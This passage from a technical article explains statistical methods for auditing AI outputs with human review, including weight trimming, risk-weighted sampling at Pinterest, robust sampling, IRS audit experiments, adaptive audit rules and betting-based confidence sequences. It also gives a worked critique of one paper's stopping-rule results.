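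After drawing the audit sample, a team can limit the effect of very large weights by trimming, which means replacing every weight above some cap with the cap. With a cap of 100, the 20 hard-to-reach failures add almost nothing to the variance. Each counts on average as a twentieth of a failure, which biases the estimate downward by 0.02 points, a bias worth accepting. Trimming the ordinary unflagged weights from 100 to 50 would make the estimate worse. It would halve the standard error to 0.11 points, but it would also count each unflagged failure as half a failure on average, a downward bias of 0.25 points. The typical total error would rise from 0.22 to 0.27 points, and extra audits would not reduce the bias.

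The team also has to choose the cap before seeing the verdicts, or it will be tempted to trim only in weeks when a heavily weighted output turns out to be a failure. Raising the audit floor before the draw avoids both the large weights and the bias from trimming them, but requires some extra audits.

### Pinterest's sampling by views and risk

Pinterest faces this trade-off every day, with tens of millions of items to choose from. Dobi and colleagues give item $j$ a sampling weight of

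$$C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\epsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is its number of views and $s_j$ its risk score. (This weight raises the chance of selection, and the estimate later divides by that chance.) The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and the small constant $\epsilon$ acts as an audit floor. New items that have no risk score yet receive a substitute, such as the day's median.

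In production, both exponents are 1, so an item's chance of selection is essentially proportional to its views times its risk score. The formula includes views because Pinterest's violation rate counts views, so an error about a popular item affects the rate more. Over a year of daily runs, sampling by views and risk score found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations per label in three policy areas as sampling by views alone.

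Finding more violations per label does not guarantee a more precise estimate, though. Dobi and colleagues show this with a simulation of 300,000 artificial items, about 0.5% of which break the rules. They varied only the exponent on the risk score and drew 500 samples of 10,000 labels for each value.

| Exponent on the risk score | Violations per 10,000 labels | Kish's effective sample size | Width of the 95% interval (exponent 1 = 1.00) |
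|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (score ignored) | 50 | 10,000 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 190 | 4,300 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 100 | 2.9 |

Moderate reliance on the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. An exponent of 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%, though the effective sample size fell to 800. With an exponent of 4, the labeled sample contained 40 times as many violations as with no score, but the interval was more than 50% wider. The fourth power turns a ninefold difference in risk score into a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of selection, so a few violations with low scores carry enormous weights. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest exponent that finds enough violations.

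They also tested the method with a risk score that was worse at separating violations from other content, as it might be when a classifier becomes outdated. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals became 27% wider with moderate deterioration and 63% wider with severe deterioration. The intervals widened because the sample contained fewer violations. Kish's effective sample size hardly changed, because the weights were no more uneven than before. Pinterest's dashboards therefore show the number of violations found next to the effective sample size.

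### Scores that are confidently wrong

An outdated score is less useful, but an overconfident one can make targeted sampling less precise than random sampling. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, start from the rule that the best audit probability is proportional to the typical size of a model's error. A team has to estimate that size, often from the model's stated confidence. If the model reports high confidence in a wrong output, that output has a tiny audit probability and a large error, and dividing the error by the probability makes the variance extremely large.

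Their remedy is a compromise between the proposed audit probabilities $p_i$ and one equal probability for everything. The version that worked best in their tests sets

$$p_i^{(\rho)}\propto p_i^{\,1-\rho},$$

scaled so that the expected number of audits stays the same. With $\rho=0$ the team uses its original probabilities, and with $\rho=1$ it audits all outputs at the same rate. In the example, $\rho=0.5$ turns the 50-to-1 ratio between flagged and unflagged audit probabilities into $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7 to 1. This is almost the Neyman plan.

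Li and colleagues choose $\rho$ by collecting some labels, using them to estimate how the model's errors vary, and picking the value that minimises the estimated variance. Because the error estimates may be wrong, they assume the worst case within a set limit, which moves the choice toward equal probabilities when the estimates are poor. If the estimate of the best $\rho$ becomes accurate as the data grow, the large-sample variance is no higher than with either the original probabilities or equal ones.

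They tested this on a survey about Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 election. When the predictive model had little training data, targeting its uncertain cases gave less precise estimates of approval than random sampling, and the compromise was more precise than both. Similarly, in three tasks where GPT-4o labelled texts and stated its confidence, sampling by stated confidence often gave wide intervals, while the compromise was essentially never worse than random sampling. However, setting the limit on the worst case too loose or too tight makes the audit probabilities too equal or too unequal.

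Wrong verdicts can cause the same trouble as wrong scores. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* reports that weighted, targeted sampling typically reduced the error of a model's estimated loss by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. The method did badly on one combination of model and data set because many labels were wrong. Plausibly, an easy example with a wrong label looks safe, so it is unlikely to be selected, but if it is selected, it counts as a serious error with a large weight.

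### How much better targeting saves

Ao and colleagues compared audit policies by total cost rather than by interval width. In their tests, an algorithm compares service configurations until the evidence is strong enough to identify the best one. Each judge score costs 1 unit and each human audit costs 20. The uniform policy audits every case with the same probability, while the Neyman policy makes the probability proportional to the estimated size of the judge's error. The March 2026 version of their paper contains two comparisons of these policies, with very different results.

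One test had four artificial configurations with success rates from 40% to 70%. When the best two were 10 points apart, the Neyman policy cut the average cost from 1,552 to 809 units, and it saved 48% to 50% across three sizes of that gap. In the other test, cases came from two equally common segments, and the variance of the judge's errors was 0.25 in one and 0.05 in the other. The policy saved 7.8% when it had to estimate these variances along the way, compared with 21.2% when it was given them at the start.

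The main difference is how much the available information reveals about the judge's errors. In the four-configuration test, the simulated judge took the true verdict (1 for a success), added 0.1 and some noise, and limited the result to between 0 and 1. About three quarters of successes therefore received a score of exactly 1, which was correct, so auditing them would have been pointless. If we ignore the audit floor, the variance formula implies that the ideal policy would reduce the variance due to auditing by roughly 70%.

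In the two-segment test, the ideal policy audits the noisy segment only 2.2 times as often as the other, and the same formula gives a 13% reduction. The policy that had to learn the variances gained less because it spread its early audits almost evenly. The 21.2% saving is larger than the formula would explain, so I would not rely on its exact size.

Both tests used artificial data, and Ao and colleagues replaced them in the main text of their November 2026 revision. One new experiment uses 385 banking queries to compare four combinations of language model and prompt. The goal is to choose a combination within one percentage point of the best. All four gave the same answer to 338 of the queries, so labeling those could not show which combination was better. Sampling only the 47 disputed queries reduced the average number of labels from 222 to 28 and the total cost by 82%.

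That shortcut works only for comparisons. All four combinations could be wrong about the same query, and a team that audits only disputed queries can't tell how often this happens. To estimate the failure rate of even one combination, it also has to audit some of the 338 undisputed queries.

### Catching failures and measuring them

The most precise plan in the example finds 78 failures, while the original plan finds 305. An engineer looking for failures to fix will prefer the original plan, but an analyst who has to report the failure rate will prefer the precise one. Tax authorities have the same conflict, and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs two kinds of audit. Operational audits target returns that probably understate the tax due, while about 15,000 research audits a year cover a stratified random sample. The IRS uses the research audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference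 between what people owe and what they pay.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. Working with the IRS, the researchers used research audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small population in which every audit result was known. Each year, an algorithm could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, using 500 pieces of information from each return. It received the results a year late, as a real tax authority would, and the first two years' choices were random. The researchers repeated the test on 20 subsets of the data.

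Their method, adaptive bin sampling, works in four steps:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. A formula converts the predictions into risk values. One setting determines whether these are nearly equal or differ sharply.
3. The algorithm groups returns with similar risk values into bins. It draws a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average risk value, then picks a return from it at random.
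4. After the audits, Horvitz–Thompson weights give an estimate for the whole population.

The algorithm can also guarantee every bin a minimum probability. Henderson and colleagues call this trimming, but it does not bias the estimate because, like an audit floor, it changes the probabilities before the draw.

| How the algorithm chose returns and estimated the average | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
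|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Adaptive bins, more even | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |
| Adaptive bins, more targeted | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
| Mostly highest predictions, estimate from the random part only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
| Mostly highest predictions, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Only highest predictions, estimate from the model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |

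The more even version of adaptive bin sampling found 3.2 times as much tax as random audits, but its estimates had 1.7 times the standard deviation of theirs. It would therefore need nearly three times as many audits to be as precise. As in the example, spreading audits more evenly can make the estimate a good deal more precise while catching only a little less. Moving from the more targeted version to the more even one reduced the standard deviation by a fifth and gave up $1 million, or 2% of the revenue.

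Keeping a small random sample beside the targeted audits, as the IRS does, raised about the same revenue as adaptive bin sampling but gave a less precise estimate. That estimate is unbiased in theory, and the 4.3% in the table reflects how few random audits it used. It uses none of the targeted audits, whereas adaptive bin sampling uses every audit both to raise revenue and to make the estimate.

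Henderson and colleagues reject the model-based estimates because public agencies often require a guarantee of unbiasedness, which these estimates lack. In the table, though, the model's estimate with some random audits was typically off by about 10%, counting both bias and standard deviation, compared with 15% for fully random audits and 25% for the more even adaptive bins. But nobody outside such an experiment knows the size of the bias. Henderson and colleagues suggest using a model to reduce the variance of their weighted estimate, and the augmented estimator is one way to do that.

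An AI team has an easier choice than the IRS in one respect, because auditing a good output takes only a reviewer's time, while auditing an honest taxpayer burdens someone who did nothing wrong. The team may also have to read every flagged output to fix or withdraw the bad ones. In the example, reading all 2,000 flagged outputs instead of 1,000 would find another 300 failures, but the standard error would stay at 0.22 points. Halving it would take about 3,800 random audits of unflagged outputs instead of 980, and those 3,800 would find only 19 failures.

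## Changing the audit rule and checking results repeatedly

The calculations so far assume that a team sets its audit rule once and looks at the result once, after the last verdict. In practice, teams use verdicts to learn where failures are common, audit more there, and watch a dashboard that recalculates the failure rate after each one. Weighting can still work when the audit rule changes if the software logs each audit probability before the random draw that decides whether to audit. Checking the failure rate repeatedly requires a different kind of confidence interval.

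### Why weighting survives a rule that learns

Suppose reviewers find several wrong answers about tax on Monday, so from Tuesday the software audits unflagged answers about tax with probability 0.05 instead of 0.01. Whether a Tuesday answer gets an audit then depends partly on which answers the software drew on Monday. The estimate still requires only the probability set for each draw, not the answer's overall chance of an audit, as when the software draws outputs one at a time.

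Number the outputs in order of arrival, and let $p_t$ be the audit probability that the software sets for output $t$. It may depend on every earlier verdict and on anything recorded about output $t$, but not on the verdict $Y_t$. If we again treat the verdicts as fixed facts, then given everything that happened before the draw,

$$E\!\left[\frac{A_tY_t}{p_t}\,\Big|\,\text{past}\right]=\frac{p_t}{p_t}\,Y_t=Y_t .$$

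The error of each term, $D_t=A_tY_t/p_t-Y_t$, therefore averages zero whatever came before it. Statisticians call such errors martingale differences. They behave like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where she can choose each stake after seeing the earlier results but no way of choosing gives her an expected profit. The sum of the errors also averages zero, so the estimated failure rate is unbiased.

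The errors are no longer independent, because Monday's draws influence Tuesday's probabilities, but they are still uncorrelated. When the software draws output $t$, any earlier error $D_s$ is already a known number, so its product with $D_t$, which averages zero, also averages zero. The variances of the errors therefore still add, and the team can estimate the standard error from the logged probabilities as before.

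The argument also covers the augmented estimator. Its judge scores can depend on earlier verdicts, as long as the software fixes each output's score before anyone audits that output. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* proves a version in which both the audit probabilities and the predictions can depend on the entire history.

### What breaks the argument

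The most tempting mistake is to recompute the audit probabilities afterwards. Suppose Monday's unflagged outputs include 1,000 answers about tax, 10 of them failures, and the software selects each answer for audit with probability 0.01. If the audits find at least one failure, the probability rises to 0.05 from Tuesday. On Friday an analyst applies the current rule to the whole week instead of looking up Monday's log. If Monday's audits found any failures, the analyst gives each one a weight of 20 instead of 100. If they found none, the estimate for Monday is zero either way. Averaged over the possible random audits, the estimate for Monday falls from 10 failures to 2. The error is this large because finding any failure on Monday triggers the rule change that leads the analyst to underweight it.

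If a team updates its AI system in the middle of the week, the weighted estimate is still unbiased for the outputs that the service produced. But if the failure rate is 1.09% in the first half of the week and the update halves it, the estimate averages 0.82%, which is neither version's failure rate. Methods for repeated checking usually assume a constant failure rate, so an update also invalidates their guarantee. Ameur and colleagues limit theirs to one frozen agent on independently drawn tasks. The team should start a new estimate with each version.

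Related outputs don't bias the estimate for a stored batch, because the audits are still random. They matter when a team uses the batch to predict how the system will do on other tasks. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. Tasks from the same repository tend to succeed or fail together, so the 400 tasks provide less information than 400 unrelated ones would. An analysis that treated the tasks as independent wrongly declared some system better than another in 18.8% of simulations. Treating each repository as one unit reduced this to 3.5%.

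### A pilot and a second wave

A team that finds continuous updating too complicated can change its rule once. Before any audits, the software assigns each output to a pilot or a second wave, without regard to whether it might be a failure. The team audits the pilot with simple, known probabilities and uses the verdicts to estimate how often each kind of output fails. It then sets the second wave's audit probabilities by Neyman allocation. The team weights each audited output based on its audit probability in its own wave, then adds the weighted failure counts from both waves to estimate the total number of failures.

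When judge scores are used, the predictions for pilot outputs must not be fitted to second-wave audits. The pilot's verdicts helped determine which outputs were audited in the second wave, so fitting to those audits could leak information about a pilot output's own verdict into its prediction.

In the example, the pilot might contain a fifth of the week's outputs, 400 flagged and 19,600 unflagged. If the team audits 100 flagged and 296 unflagged outputs, it can expect to find about 30 failures among the flagged ones and 1.5 among the unflagged ones. In nearly a quarter of such pilots, the team would find no failures among the unflagged outputs it audits, and only the audit floor would keep unflagged outputs in the second wave's audits.

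Ameur and colleagues ran 500 simulations to compare the two-wave design with an ideal audit rule set using the true failure rates. With 20,000 agent runs, the two-wave design had 7.6% more variance than the ideal rule, hardly better than the 7.7% from giving every run the same chance of being audited. The two-wave design's excess variance fell to 3.8% with 100,000 runs and 1.8% with 500,000.

Even perfect knowledge could have helped only a little in that simulation. In the running example, auditing both groups at the same rate gives about 50% more variance than Neyman allocation, so a pilot could help much more. A team that already has last month's verdicts can use those instead of running a pilot.

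### Why repeated checks mislead

An ordinary 95% confidence interval misses the true value 5% of the time if a team calculates it once. If the team recalculates it as audits accumulate, each look adds another chance to miss. The chance that at least one interval misses is about 14% with five equally spaced looks and about 19% with ten, and it approaches 100% if the team keeps checking indefinitely. It grows more slowly than 5% per look because successive intervals share most of their data.

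This matters most when people use the results to decide when to stop. Suppose a company has promised a failure rate below 1%, and a manager keeps commissioning audits until the upper end of the interval falls below 1%. The true rate in the example is 1.09%, but a random run of good outputs will sometimes push the interval low enough. The manager then stops and reports success, though the next hundred audits would probably have moved the interval back up.

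If a team plans to check its results only a few times, it can use a stricter interval each time. With five 99% intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true value is at most 5%, and each interval is about 31% wider than a 95% interval. A team that wants to check whenever it likes needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that *all* contain the true value with, say, 95% probability. The team can then stop at any time, for any reason, and the guarantee still applies to the interval it reports.

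### Building a confidence sequence by betting

Ameur and colleagues construct a confidence sequence by imagining a gambler who bets against every possible value of the failure rate. To test the claim that the rate is $\theta$, she starts with \$1. For each output, take its term in the augmented estimator and subtract $\theta$:

$$W_t(\theta)=F_t+\frac{A_t}{p_t}(Y_t-F_t)-\theta ,$$

where $F_t$ is the judge score, fixed before the audit. The gambler's money is then multiplied by $1+\lambda W_t(\theta)$, where $\lambda$ is her stake. A positive stake makes money if the true rate is higher than $\theta$, and a negative one if it is lower. The size of $W_t$ cannot exceed 1 divided by the audit floor, so a stake smaller than the floor can never bankrupt her.

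If the claim is true, $W_t$ averages zero given the past, so the game is fair and her expected wealth stays at \$1 however long she plays. By Ville's inequality, her chance of *ever* reaching \$20 is then at most one in 20. If the chance were higher, she could quit on reaching \$20 and have an expected wealth above \$1, which is impossible in a fair game. The confidence interval at any moment contains every value of $\theta$ against which she has less than \$20. There is therefore at least a 95% probability that the interval contains the true rate at every check.

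The gambler doesn't know beforehand whether a claimed rate is too high or too low, so she puts half of her dollar on each possibility. She can spread each half over several stakes that she fixes in advance.

In the example with plain weighting, every judge score is 0, and the audits again find 300 flagged failures with a weight of 2 and five unflagged ones with a weight of 100. The gambler tests the claim that the failure rate is 0.2%, using a stake of 0.005, half of the audit floor of 0.01. Each unflagged failure multiplies her money by about 1.5, and each flagged failure by about 1.01. Each of the other 99,695 outputs reduces her money by 0.001%. The 50 cents she bet on a higher rate grows to about \$28, which rules out 0.2%.

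Repeating the calculation for other values gives an interval from about 0.3% to 2.0%. The ordinary interval from the same audits ran from 0.7% to 1.5%, so allowing checks at any time roughly doubles the width. A different stake would change the limits somewhat.

Ameur and colleagues compared ordinary 95% intervals with a confidence sequence on 200 simulated streams of up to 3,000 agent runs, recalculating both after every run. The ordinary intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the streams, compared with 99.5% for the confidence sequence, which was wider on average at the final look. Some of the ordinary intervals' misses probably came early, when they were based on very few audits. A team that first looks after several hundred audits would therefore do better than 53.5%, but would still fall short of 95% if it looked often enough.

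*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* presents AAELI, a method that makes such sequences narrower. It first audits at a uniform rate until it has at least 30 human labels. It then repeatedly updates its audit rule and its predictions, using only earlier labels, and learns how much to rely on each of several automated judges. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, AAELI needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the next-best method.

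A 21% reduction in labels is worthwhile, but the total is still high. An ordinary 95% interval of the same width, calculated once from a simple random sample, needs at most about 385 labels, even without a judge. An interval 10 points wide is useful for comparing chatbots that each win about half the time, but it is almost useless for estimating a failure rate near 1%.

### Audits that arrive late

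A dashboard also has to handle audits that the software has requested but reviewers haven't finished. Until the verdicts arrive, these audits bias the estimate in the same way as lost ones. Reweighting the finished audits is again safe only if the unfinished ones are typical.

Ao and colleagues instead widen the interval by enough to cover anything the missing verdicts could show. In the augmented estimator, an audit can change the total by at most 1 divided by its audit probability, and therefore by at most 1 divided by the floor. The extra half-width is

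$$\frac{\text{pending audits}}{\text{audit floor}\times\text{number of outputs}} .$$

If 20 of the example's 1,980 audits (about 1%) are pending, the formula adds 20/(0.01 × 100,000), or 2 percentage points, of uncertainty, which is more than the failure rate itself. The formula gives every pending audit the largest possible weight. If all 20 concern flagged outputs, each has a weight of only 2, and together they can change the estimate by at most 0.04 percentage points. A team that logs its audit probabilities can add up the actual weights of the pending audits and avoid most of the unnecessary widening.

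Because the extra term covers the worst case, the interval remains valid even if failures take longer to review than good outputs. If the backlog stays below a fixed size, the term shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of outputs, faster than the rest of the interval. Ao and colleagues warn that requesting more audits to speed up a decision can instead delay it by lengthening the queue. For a weekly report, waiting for the last verdict is simpler.

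### Support tickets and MT-Bench

Ao and colleagues use confidence sequences to decide when to stop comparing service configurations. Their algorithm keeps evaluating the current leader and its closest challenger until the leader's lower limit is above every other configuration's upper limit. If the intervals are valid, the chance of choosing the wrong configuration is at most 5%.

The support-ticket test mentioned earlier, in which the algorithm chose correctly in all 40 trials, compared three combinations of language model and prompt for assigning ticket priorities. Each trial had at most 200 evaluations and a 10% audit rate. That audit rate alone accounts for the reported 90% saving in audit costs.

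The test was also easier than it sounds. The automated judge saw each ticket's correct priority before grading the answer. All three combinations assigned priorities about equally well, and the winner led by 0.17 on a scale of 0 to 1 because the score penalised answers for length, which software can measure without human help.

Ao and colleagues explain the 40 correct choices by saying that the gap was large enough for the confidence sequences to separate the winner from the others. Their published formula implies otherwise. For $n$ evaluations of one configuration and an audit floor $p_{\min}$, the half-width for the judge's average error is

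$$w=\frac{1.7}{n}\sqrt{v\left(\ln\ln(2v)+0.72\,\ln\frac{5.2}{\alpha}\right)},\qquad v=\frac{n}{p_{\min}^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the 5% error allowance that goes to this interval, or about 0.0083 with three configurations. With a floor of 0.1 and 100 evaluations, $v$ is 10,000. The two terms in the brackets are 2.29 and 4.63, so

$$w\approx\frac{1.7\sqrt{10{,}000\times6.93}}{100}\approx4.5 .$$

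The score can only lie between 0 and 1, so an interval extending 4.5 in each direction excludes no possible score. Distinguishing two configurations whose scores differ by 0.17 would take about 330,000 evaluations of each. The interval is so wide because the formula assumes every weighted error could be as large as 10 in either direction and does not account for how much the errors actually vary.

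The algorithm therefore could not have met its published stopping rule within 200 evaluations. It presumably chose whichever configuration had the highest estimate when the trial reached its limit. The 40 correct choices show that the weighted point estimate can detect a large difference with about 20 human verdicts per trial, but they do not test the 95% guarantee. Choosing correctly in 40 out of 40 trials is also compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%.

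The experiments may have used a narrower bound than the published one. In a separate test of late audits, the algorithm compared two models whose accuracies were 0.93 apart and stopped after an average of 93 to 183 evaluations, depending on the audit policy. Under the published formula, the half-width after 93 evaluations would be about 2 even with an audit floor of 0.3, which is far too wide to stop. The appendix contains no other bound, so readers cannot check whether the one in the code was valid. The intervals passed a coverage test on 1,000 series of simulated yes-or-no outcomes, but that test involved no selective audits or weights.

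The algorithm did much worse on MT-Bench, a collection of conversations in which people chose the better of two chatbots' answers. It had to find the best of six language models, again within 200 evaluations. It succeeded in 32% of 40 trials, compared with 17% expected from guessing, and no trial met the stopping rule. Accuracy rose from 20% at a 5% audit rate to 45% at a 50% rate, but the paper lists only ten trials per rate, which cannot produce a figure of 45%.

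Ao and colleagues blame the judge's bias and the small differences between the best models. But weighting removes the bias on average, so the small number of human verdicts is probably a better explanation than bias alone. At a 5% audit rate, a trial had only about ten verdicts for six models, and each verdict had a weight of about 20.

The main text of the November 2026 revision leaves out both tests and replaces the width formula with one that is easier to prove valid but gives even wider intervals, with a width of about 6.1 in the same case. In a new simulation with four configurations, the intervals contained the true values in all 1,000 runs, but no run had stopped by round 2,000.
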